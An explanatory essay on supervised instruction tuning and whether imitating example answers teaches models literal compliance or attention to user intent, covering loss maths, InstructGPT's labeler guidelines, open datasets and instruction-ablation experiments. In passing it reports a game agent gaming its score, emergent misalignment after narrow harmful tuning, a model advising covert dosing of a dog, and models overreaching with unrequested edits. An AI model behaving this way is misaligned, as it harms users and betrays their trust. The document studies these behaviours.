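# Literal compliance and supervised instruction tuning

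## Training on example answers, and what it leaves undecided

In supervised instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, developers start with a language model that already continues text fluently. They train it further on pairs of requests and example answers until it answers new requests the way the examples do. Each pair is a demonstration, and the person or other model that wrote the answer is the demonstration writer.

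When people ask for things, they leave out conditions, phrase orders as questions and make mistakes. A demonstration writer who gets such a request has to decide what the person is asking for, and the example answer records that decision. A model trained on many thousands of these answers might learn to satisfy the wording of a request or to serve the purpose behind it. The mathematics of the training partly settles which it learns, but less than one might expect.

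### The stages a model goes through

In pretraining, the first stage, developers set the network's weights at random and train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering a request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a model should not continue with a request for a cake recipe.

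Supervised instruction tuning comes next. In the tutorial's example, a demonstration pairs the request "Where is the capital of the US?" with the answer "Washington, DC".

Preference training comes next. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments so that it gives preferred answers higher scores. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes using this order to build InstructGPT, an early assistant model.

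Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the answers, for instance by checking a sum or running tests on code. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, points out that the standard objective differs from that of preference training only in the source of the reward.

An assistant is trained in a sequence of stages, and any of them may be responsible when it takes a request too literally. To learn what supervised tuning contributed, researchers have to vary the example answers and keep everything else fixed.

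### What the tuning loss asks for

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single demonstration with request x and answer tokens y₁ to yₘ, it is

loss = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability the model gives to a token, in view of the request and the earlier answer tokens. The sum inside the brackets equals log p(y | x), the log probability of the whole answer. The request appears only as a condition: the model gets no credit for predicting it. Counting the answer alone is a convention, and Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, tried counting the request's tokens too, which helped most when requests were long and answers short.

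The loss falls only when the model assigns more probability to what the writer wrote. It does not measure whether the answer helped the requester or fitted the words of the request.

It is possible to say exactly where it stops falling. Write q(y | x) for the distribution of answers that writers give to request x. The average loss on that request splits into two parts:

− Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) = − Σ q(y | x) log q(y | x) + Σ q(y | x) log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

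The first term on the right is the entropy of the writers' answers, which measures how much the answers vary and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when p equals q, meaning the model gives each answer as often as the writers did. Fan gives this derivation, and Zeng and colleagues reach the same result and relate the method to behavioural cloning, the copying of an expert's recorded actions.

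An example makes this less abstract. A programmer types "Can you suggest changes to this function?" to a coding assistant. (Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* uses nearly the same sentence, with the warning that its model Claude will sometimes only suggest changes when the user may have wanted them made.) Suppose 100 writers answer this request. Seventy make the changes, and thirty list them and leave the code alone. If the model makes the changes with probability p, its average loss on this choice is

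− 0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln (1 − p)

This curve is lowest at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. The loss rises to 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, and it would be infinite for a model that never listed the changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that the penalty for leaving out a kind of answer that the demonstrations contain has no upper limit, so supervised tuning fits the frequencies of answers and does not separate right ones from wrong ones.

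A perfect imitator therefore edits the function 70 times in 100 and lists changes the other 30. Suppose users are split the same way as the writers, so that 70% of the people who send this sentence want edits. An imitator that cannot tell the two groups apart gives people what they wanted in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Always editing would raise this to 70%, but with a higher training loss.

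However, if the rest of the request contains some sign of what the user wants, and the writers responded to that sign, the model can learn to do the same, because p matches q separately for each full request. The split also may not be visible in use, because developers and testers often have a model output its most likely token at every step, as Hewitt and colleagues did in their evaluations. With that setting, the 70/30 model would most likely edit the function every time.

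### Instructions, intentions and two ways to go wrong

Getting this request right could mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed what one might want an AI system to conform to: instructions (the system does what I tell it to do), expressed intentions (it does what I mean it to do), revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the same list.

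Gabriel illustrates why following instructions literally isn't enough with King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In a more recent example, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it kept circling to collect points without ever finishing the race. Gabriel calls the difference between what is asked for and what is intended the "instruction-intention gap". He thinks closing it may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people understand what others imply.

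In a language model, literal compliance means satisfying the stated wording of a request whether or not this serves the requester's purpose, which is what they want the answer to achieve, stated or not. The opposite fault is overreach, which means departing from what someone asked because of a guess about their purpose. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of problems in a function. A model that returns only the list is complying literally if the programmer wanted the function fixed, and a model that rewrites the file is overreaching if the programmer wanted a list to think over. Overreach may well make the programmer angrier, since they have to find and undo the unwanted edit, whereas asking for a fix takes only one more message.

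Neither habit is right for everybody. Anthropic's guide gives developers a choice of two opposite standing instructions. With one, Claude infers the most useful action and proceeds. With the other, it sticks to information and recommendations unless the user clearly asks for changes.

The line between wording and purpose is also less sharp than it sounds. Read strictly, "Can you suggest changes?" is a question about ability, and "Yes" answers it, but hardly anyone means that by a literal reading. There also isn't always a definite purpose to find. Gabriel notes, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, that intentions are typically partial and that people fill them in as they go, so the programmer may not have decided yet. Intentions can also be mistaken or harmful, which is why Gabriel's list continues past them. Good conduct therefore involves more than serving a purpose well, though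 that is the part discussed here.

A demonstration reflects only what its writer took the instruction's purpose to be. OpenAI made this point about InstructGPT, saying that the model's behaviour followed the preferences of its labelers and the guidance its researchers gave them.

### Two hypotheses and the evidence between them

The result that p equals q concerns requests of the kind the writers answered, with unlimited data. Real datasets often hold one answer per request, and users send requests that nobody has answered before. What the model does with those depends on the rule it has drawn from the examples. Imagine a learner that considers only two rules. One is "satisfy the wording", the other "serve the purpose". It begins with some degree of belief in each and updates by Bayes' theorem, which Fan uses in the same way for a learner working out its task from examples. In terms of odds:

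odds after (purpose : wording) = odds before × the product, over all demonstrations, of Pr(answer | purpose) / Pr(answer | wording)

Most demonstrations don't change the odds between the two rules. Both rules lead to "Washington, DC", and if both give that answer a probability of 0.95, the ratio of the probabilities is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after ten thousand such demonstrations. These demonstrations can still teach the model a good deal about tone, layout and length.

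The function request is different because the two kinds of writer usually respond to it differently. Suppose a writer who serves the purpose edits the code with probability 0.9, and one who satisfies the wording does so with probability 0.1. Each demonstration in which the writer edits the code multiplies the odds in favour of purpose by 9, and each one in which the writer lists changes divides them by 9. Three demonstrations with edits multiply the odds by 729, and a fourth would lead even a learner that started at 1,000 to 1 for the wording to favour purpose.

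If a dataset of 10,000 demonstrations contains ten requests whose literal wording differs from what the user meant, only those ten provide evidence about which to follow. The dataset's total size therefore matters less than how the writers answered unclear and mistaken requests, and what instructions they had for handling them.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the general pattern with other pairs of rules in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes, using data in which a grammatical rule (the main verb ends in "-ing", say) and a surface rule (the sentence contains "the") gave the same labels. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagreed. In a further round, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with examples that only the grammatical rule fitted. How many of these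 a model needed depended on its pretraining, which, in terms of the odds formula, had set the odds before tuning began. The released RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, needed few or none. Models with little pretraining could represent the grammatical feature but still relied on the surface one.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to current practice. It used midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and tuning in which a model reads documents on a chosen subject. One copy of the open model GLM-4.5-Air read about dispatchers of trading ships who maximise profit, and another read about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. Both then went through supervised tuning on the same 8,192 demonstrations. In all of them, profit and the charter favoured the same crew. On test cases where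 they favoured different crews, the first copy chose profit 92% of the time and the second chose the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the opposing motive, the first copy chose profit 46% of the time and the second chose the charter 13% of the time.

This is close to what the odds formula predicts. Thousands of ambiguous demonstrations left the earlier leaning in place, and a small number of divergent ones overturned it. However, the setting is invented, and it concerns profit and charters rather than wording and purpose.

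Ambiguous examples can teach a model different broader preferences, depending on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical statements of preference about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

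Such a head start may not last. In OpenAI's 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one version of an o4-mini-sized model on fictional documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on documents about badly behaved ones. Both versions then went through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They performed similarly on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

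### Where the two-rule picture breaks down

A learner with only two rules to choose from can become certain of a wrong one. In the example of the 100 writers, seventy edits against thirty lists multiply the odds in favour of the purpose rule by 9⁴⁰, around 10³⁸, and the learner concludes that it should edit nine times in ten. But the writers edited seven times in ten. A third rule that matches this rate fits their answers about 4.7 million times better than the purpose rule does, and a learner that can consider it ends up at 70/30, which minimises the loss. Baines and colleagues have a result that looks like this. In one run, 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit, and the rest were ambiguous. If the model were choosing between two rules, the opposed examples would cancel and leave the earlier motive untouched. Instead, both motives weakened, as they would if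 the model were picking up a mixture.

When several rules fit the training data, networks also tend to favour some over others. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes models that were tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area and then gave villainous answers to unrelated questions, though nothing in the data required this. The models could learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the outcome, which is a reason to be cautious about intuitions about what a model will learn from its examples. Theory cannot yet reliably predict this either. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives what tuning will generalise to and how much pretraining influences it, but only for diagonal linear networks, which are far simpler than any language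 model.

Whether a model follows the wording of a request or its purpose is hardest to settle if the model learns no single rule. It might instead learn a separate habit for each type of request, so that it edits code when someone asks for suggestions, corrects a false date in a history question, and still obeys a word limit that ruins the answer. Hewitt and colleagues found something like this when a model tuned only on poems still wrote ordinary recipes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers an account of when a habit stays confined to the context where it was learned. Across 120 tuned models, this tended to happen if the training context had put the model in a state far from its default persona, the character it shows without special prompting. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.72. On this account, habits learned from ordinary requests to an ordinary assistant should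 spread most easily.

Even there the spread can be uneven. The charter in the shipping experiment had seven clauses, and in one version the demonstrations, now all in line with the charter, covered only five. The models followed those five about as well as they could. On the other two, which appeared only in the midtraining documents, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, against 19% for a copy trained without those documents. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. If learning to read requests for their purpose works at all like learning to follow a charter, demonstrations with one kind of request will only partly carry over to other kinds, and testers will have to check each kind separately.

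## What InstructGPT's demonstration writers were told to do

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by tuning its 2020 model GPT-3, is the best-documented early case of developers instructing demonstration writers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the people who wrote the demonstrations, the requests they received and a good part of their instructions.

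### The writers and the requests they answered

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. It called them labelers because they also compared and rated models' answers. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive requests, and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flagging and a score of 6 out of 7 on the demonstrations, though it made the final choice subjectively. The test focused heavily on spotting offensive or harmful content, and no part of it specifically measured how well a candidate could infer the purpose of a vague request.

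Of the 12,725 requests in the training set for supervised tuning, labelers wrote 11,295 and customers submitted 1,430. OpenAI needed labelers to write requests at the start because few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Often a labeler wrote an instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, along with several tweets and the right answer for each. OpenAI turned this into several demonstrations by showing different sets of the tweet-answer pairs as context. Someone who writes both the request and the answer doesn't have to infer what another person wanted, so this problem may hardly have come up for most of the data.

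Labelers marked 5.1% of the training requests as ambiguous. They didn't check every request for ambiguity, but at that rate the whole set would contain about 650 ambiguous requests. They marked 25.6% as containing explicit constraints, such as a length limit. Obeying a length limit usually serves the requester too, so most of those demonstrations wouldn't change the odds between the wording rule and the purpose rule.

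### The instructions

OpenAI asked labelers to "do their best to infer the intent of the user" and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. It also asked them to consider what users want without saying so, such as a true answer. Skipping unclear requests keeps wild guesses out of the data, but it also means the model gets no examples of a writer asking what the user meant when asking makes most sense.

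While collecting training data, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, since truthfulness and harmlessness were, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, what they really cared about. The long excerpt that OpenAI published comes from the evaluation instructions, which explain how to judge finished answers, so the instructions for writing demonstrations may have differed. OpenAI also kept revising its instructions during the project.

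According to the excerpt, a helpful answer follows the user's intention. One example is "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Another is remembering that "football" need not mean American football. If an instruction is too confusing, a good answer asks for clarification and explains what is confusing about it. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer refutes the premise. (InstructGPT itself sometimes accepted false premises, probably because few of its training requests contained any.)

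OpenAI also warned labelers against overreach. A polite reply to an email should not say that the user is busy this time but free next weekend unless the user said so, though an email to Socrates can safely include invented context. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labelers imagine which answer they would prefer from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

Labelers also rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction and whether it failed to follow "the correct instruction / task". None of the questions covered whether the output would get the user what they were after, so labelers could express that only through the overall rating.

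### One request, two defensible answers

OpenAI wrote some sample requests to resemble the ones its customers sent. One was "Look up 'cowboy' on Google and give me the results," which required web access that InstructGPT did not have.

Two labelers could interpret this request differently. One might think the user wants to learn about cowboys and mentions Google only because that is how people look things up. She would write a short paragraph about cattle herding on horseback. The other might think the user wants a list of search results. Since the model can't search and a made-up list would be untruthful, he would write that it can't use Google and offer to explain the word instead.

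Both labelers have inferred an intent, and each can cite a guideline. Helpfulness took priority in training, which seems to favour the first labeler, but only if she has guessed the intent correctly. If the customer owns a western-wear shop and wants to know which sites rank highest, her paragraph is useless, while the second labeler's admission at least saves some time. An unsure labeler could ask OpenAI's researchers, who ruled on edge cases in a chat room they shared with the contractors. A ruling would make the labelers consistent with each other, but their responses might still not match what the customer wanted, because the researchers were also guessing.

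Only one of the two answers would have reached the model, because each request seems to have had a single demonstration. OpenAI counts 12,845 labeler-written requests and 1,533 customer requests, including validation data, and the same number of demonstrations for each group. Training could therefore reflect a disagreement between labelers only through their answers to similar requests. For an unusual request, the model may learn only the interpretation of the labeler who happened to receive it.

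### How far labelers agreed

Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement on comparisons between models' answers, not on demonstrations. Labelers who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, and researchers in earlier work on summaries had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Vague instructions are probably not the main reason for the remaining disagreement, because all nineteen labelers who answered a survey said the instructions made it clear what they should do.

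It is hard to say whether these figures overstate or understate how much demonstration writers differ in reading a request. Writers should differ more than people comparing answers, who may see the possible readings side by side, because writers have to think of the readings themselves. However, many disagreements in comparisons are presumably about style or length, between two answers based on the same reading of the request.

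### The same problem in three open datasets

Other developers soon collected their own human demonstrations and handled unclear, mistaken or unwise requests differently. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) includes the guidelines for a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The project's rule on unclear requests is stricter than OpenAI's. Writers should ask for clarification, and should not answer if the reply "could run counter to an alternative interpretation of the prompt". Under this rule, either cowboy answer would be risky, so the writer should probably ask what the user wants.

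For unwise requests in fields such as medicine, law and chemistry, OpenAssistant's writers had to warn of the dangers and tell the user to consult a professional before acting. Kilcher and colleagues based this approach on informed consent and preferred it to refusing whole categories of request, though writers still had to refuse illegal or highly inappropriate ones. The guidelines have no specific rule for requests based on a mistake. Writers had to give verified information and not dodge questions, which suggests they should correct the user but doesn't quite require it.

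Volunteers also wrote OpenAssistant's requests, and the same guidelines told them not to submit one "without a clear request" or with typos. To the extent that they complied, the rule about asking for clarification rarely applied. Several volunteers could reply to the same message, and others then ranked the replies, so the data can show where writers read a request differently, which InstructGPT's demonstrations cannot.

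Databricks, a software company, collected more than 15,000 records from its own employees for its Dolly dataset. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi put the number of employees at close to 5,000 and conceded that they were mostly men at a tech company. Databricks kept its guidelines "succinct by design" so that more people would finish the task, and warned that this may have reduced rigour. Halfway through, employees could start answering each other's questions, but they had to rephrase each question first and choose only ones they could be expected to answer correctly. A writer can therefore rewrite an unclear request until it is clear, which leaves no record in the data of the original wording or of the need to interpret it.

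Hugging Face's *No Robots* is a set of 10,000 human-written demonstrations modelled on InstructGPT's. Its mix of tasks is almost identical, with 45.6% text generation and 12.4% open questions in both. Hugging Face left the annotation process and annotator fields blank in the dataset's documentation, which therefore contains no guidance on how a writer should handle an unclear request.

Lambert (2023), one of the dataset's authors, also wrote instructions for comparing answers, partly derived from OpenAI's. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful", so raters judge by their own preferences rather than an absent user's, as they did under OpenAI's approach. The instructions still guard against some literal readings. They list as unhelpful an answer that "just says that they can do the requested action" without doing it, such as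 replying "Yes" to "Can you suggest changes to this function?"

### When another model writes the answers

Developers still pay people to write and label training data. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026) lists crowdworkers from Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific, and describes them as fast and cheap but of variable quality and training. Other companies supply specialists. One of them, Mercor, recommends in *Writing great instructions* that clients keep a spreadsheet of clarifications, since annotators find many edge cases early in a project. It warns against leaving the clarifications in a Slack channel, where newcomers struggle to catch up on them.

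The technical reports of recent open models, however, mostly describe answers that other models wrote. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI took requests from existing collections and replaced answers from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, lists the sources of its roughly 2.1 million demonstrations. WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, supplied 302,406, and OpenAssistant supplied 7,132, or about one in 300. Many of the requests therefore still come from people, but many of the answers reflect GPT-4.1's interpretation of what those people meant. If GPT-4.1 tends to interpret requests literally, models trained on its answers will learn that tendency.

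*Motif 3* (2026) drew its supervised data mainly from selected Nemotron datasets, which the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes, and added collected and synthetic examples. For tasks that take many steps, the developers used a preliminary version of the model to identify the decisions that tended to go wrong in failed attempts, then generated similar cases with corrected actions.

A student model learns to interpret requests as its teacher does. Commercial models have usually been through preference training and reinforcement learning before they write demonstrations for other models, so a student may pick up a habit that reinforcement learning created without going through reinforcement learning itself. Someone who finds such a student too literal might blame supervised tuning, since it was the only tuning the student had, even though it only passed on a habit from the teacher's earlier training.

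Developers add their own choices when they instruct the teacher model and when they filter its output. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes both for a model that carries out statistical tests. Its developers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 4,611 worked analyses, always in the same five steps, from a first look at the data to a conclusion. They kept the 3,851 that passed automatic checks, including whether the conclusion matched the known correct decision. This kind of filter is reliable because each task has a right answer, but it does little to show whether the analysis was the one the person needed.

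Most everyday requests have no answer key. For open-ended tasks, developers often have a judge model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for that task, and whoever writes the rubric has a say in which reading counts as correct. Suppose a teacher model answers the cowboy request with a paragraph 70% of the time and admits that it can't search the other 30%. If the judge accepts 90% of the paragraphs and half of the admissions, the share of paragraphs among the surviving demonstrations is

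(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.78 ≈ 81%

and this is the share the student learns to reproduce. It belongs to neither the teacher nor the judge alone.

Borrowing answers has practical benefits, which helps explain why the practice has spread. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes its own queries, answers and rubrics. Tuned on a stronger teacher's highest-scoring answers, the model performed slightly better than the version from the original pipeline. Using the teacher's answers in a form of preference training made it worse.

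### What a writer can know about an absent user

OpenAI told the labelers who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations to infer the user's intent, so a model that imitates them well should infer it too. Imitating example answers therefore doesn't have to teach a model literal compliance, though this argument doesn't prove that InstructGPT's demonstrations never taught it.

The demonstrations also seem to have worked well. OpenAI tuned other copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the model tuned on demonstrations only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8%. But Ouyang and colleagues attribute this largely to the tasks. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly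 wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The comparison varied too many things at once to show that the guidelines caused the preference.

Labelers' comparisons, as well as their demonstrations, helped determine the supervised model before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained it for 16 passes over the data. The loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but people still preferred the results of longer training. OpenAI chose the final version by its score from a reward model trained on the labelers' comparisons.

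The more serious difficulty is that labelers had so little information. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler who saw only the text could infer a different intention from the user's, and that labelers could not see where an answer would be used. At one stage OpenAI had labelers judge whether outputs were potentially harmful, then stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would use them. OpenAI kept asking labelers to guess users' purposes, though, which requires much the same speculation.

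Another of OpenAI's sample requests is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The sender might be exhausted, in the wrong profession, or writing a magazine column. A labeler can't find out which, so they write five sensible ideas, and a labeler who cared only about the wording would also write five ideas. When a careful reader has only the words to go on, inferring the purpose and complying literally often lead to the same answer, and that answer doesn't favour either rule.

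This matters more once the model is in use, because it may then have information the labelers lacked, such as an earlier conversation or a folder of files. Labelers who never had that information couldn't demonstrate how a good reader would use it.

Some data does come from writers who knew the person they were answering. *TACT* (2026) describes an English-tutoring model tuned on recorded lessons, with the real teacher's next message as the target answer. The request includes the earlier conversation, a profile of the learner and, in half of the examples, a hint about the learner's latest move. Because the request contains some of what the teacher knew, the model can learn how the answer depends on the learner.

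Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of 40 contractors. But both groups were reading strangers' requests, so adding labelers could not make up for the absence of the users who wrote them. If both groups misread a kind of request in the same way, the model's answers would reflect that misreading and still score well.

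A direct test of how much the guidelines matter would give writers different instructions for the same requests and compare the resulting models. Ouyang and colleagues did not do this, and said that the effect of different instruction sets on labelers' data and on the model needed more study. *AutoMaster* (2026) made a similar comparison with a model as the writer. An AI agent wrote "skills", plain-language directions meant to suppress a teacher model's bad habits and bring out useful ones. Students that learned from the directed teacher did better on all three benchmarks than students that learned from the same teacher without directions, with the same tasks, number of demonstrations and training recipe. The agent also selected which demonstrations to use, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the directions. But leaving the directions in the training requests raised average performance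 further, even though the students' target answers were identical and the directions were absent at test time. The benchmarks measured success at tasks, so it is still unknown whether such directions would change how a student interprets an unclear request.

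## Training with altered or missing instructions

Between 2021 and 2024, several teams tuned models on data in which the requests were cut down, misleading or missing. The models still did surprisingly well, though they should have done worse if tuning teaches a model to work out what people want. Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, and only some of the findings have been retested more recently.

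### Task definitions cut down to the answer format

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks that each come with a written definition and worked examples. They tuned a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 on some of the tasks and tested it on 119 others. For some copies of the model, they removed everything from the definitions except the permitted answers. One task, for instance, is to choose which of two possible middle sentences makes a short story incoherent. Its shortened definition reads "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with open-ended answers, they deleted the whole definition.

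The copies of the model trained with cut-down definitions scored almost as well as those trained with full ones. The pattern held for larger models too. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly the right answer on 59.2% of classification items when trained with full definitions and 56.6% when trained with cut-down ones. On open-ended tasks, its score for word overlap with a reference answer was 48.8 with full definitions and 45.8 with cut-down ones. Before tuning, it scored 4.4% on classification and 14.3 on open-ended tasks.

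A second experiment used the original definitions but gave worked examples with wrong answers in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference to the 770-million-parameter model. With 200 items per task, correct examples gave slightly better results.

To find out where the improvement came from, Kung and Peng scored a baseline that guesses at random among the permitted answers. It was right 42.6% of the time. Tuning the T5 model on one item per task raised its accuracy from 12.8% to 43%, no better than if it had learned only which answers were permitted and guessed among them. The share of its answers that were permitted rose from 27% to 97%. With 200 items per task, its accuracy reached 52%, which guessing can't explain.

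The results with cut-down definitions are weaker evidence than they appear. The models saw the same kind of definition in testing as in training, and the prompt still included worked examples. A couple of solved items are often enough to work out the task, so the definitions may only have been redundant. The losses also look bigger when compared with the models' margin over guessing. LLaMA-7B scored 16.5 points above guessing with full definitions, and cutting them down lowered its score by 2.6 points, about a sixth of that margin.

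Alpaca, however, did make use of the task definitions. Stanford researchers created it by tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 varied requests. When Kung and Peng tested it without further tuning, removing the definitions lowered its score on open-ended tasks from 44.4 to 34.8.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) ran a related experiment on newer models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They damaged the instructions in about 123,000 demonstrations by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. Llama-3.1-70B tuned only on damaged instructions scored 78.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 78.1 when tuned on clean ones. On grade-school maths problems, the scores were 82.0 and 82.3. In a smaller run, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on instructions with all their words shuffled did about as well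 as one tuned on the originals.

However, most of the damage to the instructions was mild. One of the paper's shuffled instructions begins "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier", which is still easy to understand. Tuning of any kind also barely changed the test scores, so they can't show much about which part of the tuning data matters. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 85.7 on MMLU before tuning and between 85.7 and 85.8 after nearly every version of it.

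### The claim that alignment is superficial

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small number of demonstrations should be enough for that later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, with varied requests and answers in a consistent style. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, and the team wrote or adapted the rest. On 300 test requests, crowd workers judged the resulting model's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. In tests with a smaller model, using up to 16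 times as much data from a single source didn't improve the answers.

Most of these test requests had a plain meaning, so a good answer to them is little evidence that the model considers the purpose behind a request. A few requests in the safety tests did require the model to infer the purpose. One came from someone whose neighbour's dog kept barking at night, and who wanted something to slip into its food that would "look natural". The model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues report that the model was more likely to answer unsafely when a malicious intent was only implied. But it had been trained on just 13 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests, so it's unclear whether it missed the intent or had not learned to refuse.

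### Answers without requests

If tuning only teaches format, it might not need requests at all. Hewitt and colleagues replaced every request in the LIMA demonstrations with an empty string and tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on the answers alone. They call this response tuning. The loss is the usual one without the request, so the model is trained to produce answers but not to match them to requests.

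A judge model compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a copy tuned on the full demonstrations, and picked the better answer to each request. Equal models would each win 50% of the time. The response-tuned models won about 43% of the time, and the untuned ones less than 5%.

A possible explanation is that many answers begin by restating the question, which would still expose the model to the request. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that just under 10% of the answers did so. They removed most of the restatements and got nearly the same win rate for OLMo.

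Their preferred explanation is that the pretrained model can already match answers to requests. To check this, they took pairs of requests and measured how often the model gave a request's own answer a higher probability than the other request's answer. Tuning did not improve this rate, which was 80.4% for the untuned Llama-2 and 77.4% for the tuned one. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

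An example with invented numbers shows how a pretrained model could have the ability to answer a request and still not answer it. Suppose someone asks the model for a tiramisu recipe, and it gives a probability of 0.1% to a tiramisu recipe, 0.001% to an omelette recipe and the rest to a list of further requests. Tuning then multiplies the weight of anything that looks like an answer by 100,000, whatever the request. The weights become 10,000 for the tiramisu recipe, 100 for the omelette recipe and about 100 for the list. When these are rescaled to add up to 100%, the tiramisu recipe gets about 98%, so the model now answers the request even though the adjustment did not depend on it.

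Hewitt and colleagues built almost exactly this by hand. At each step they multiplied Llama-2's probability for every token by a weight from three rules and rescaled:

new probability of a token = (pretrained probability × rule weight) / (the sum of these products over all tokens)

The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. The second changes the weights of 15 fixed tokens. For example, it makes "I" and "We" less likely, because the pretrained model tended to begin mistaken refusals with them. The third penalises tokens already in the answer. None of the rules depends on the request. With all three, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against the fully tuned copy. It won 10.4% without the rule about endings, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the token changes.

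They also tuned models on a single narrow task each, where the answers have the wrong form for nearly everything else. Most of these models still answered general requests far better than an untuned one:

| What the model was given | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained only) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 grade-school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
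| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
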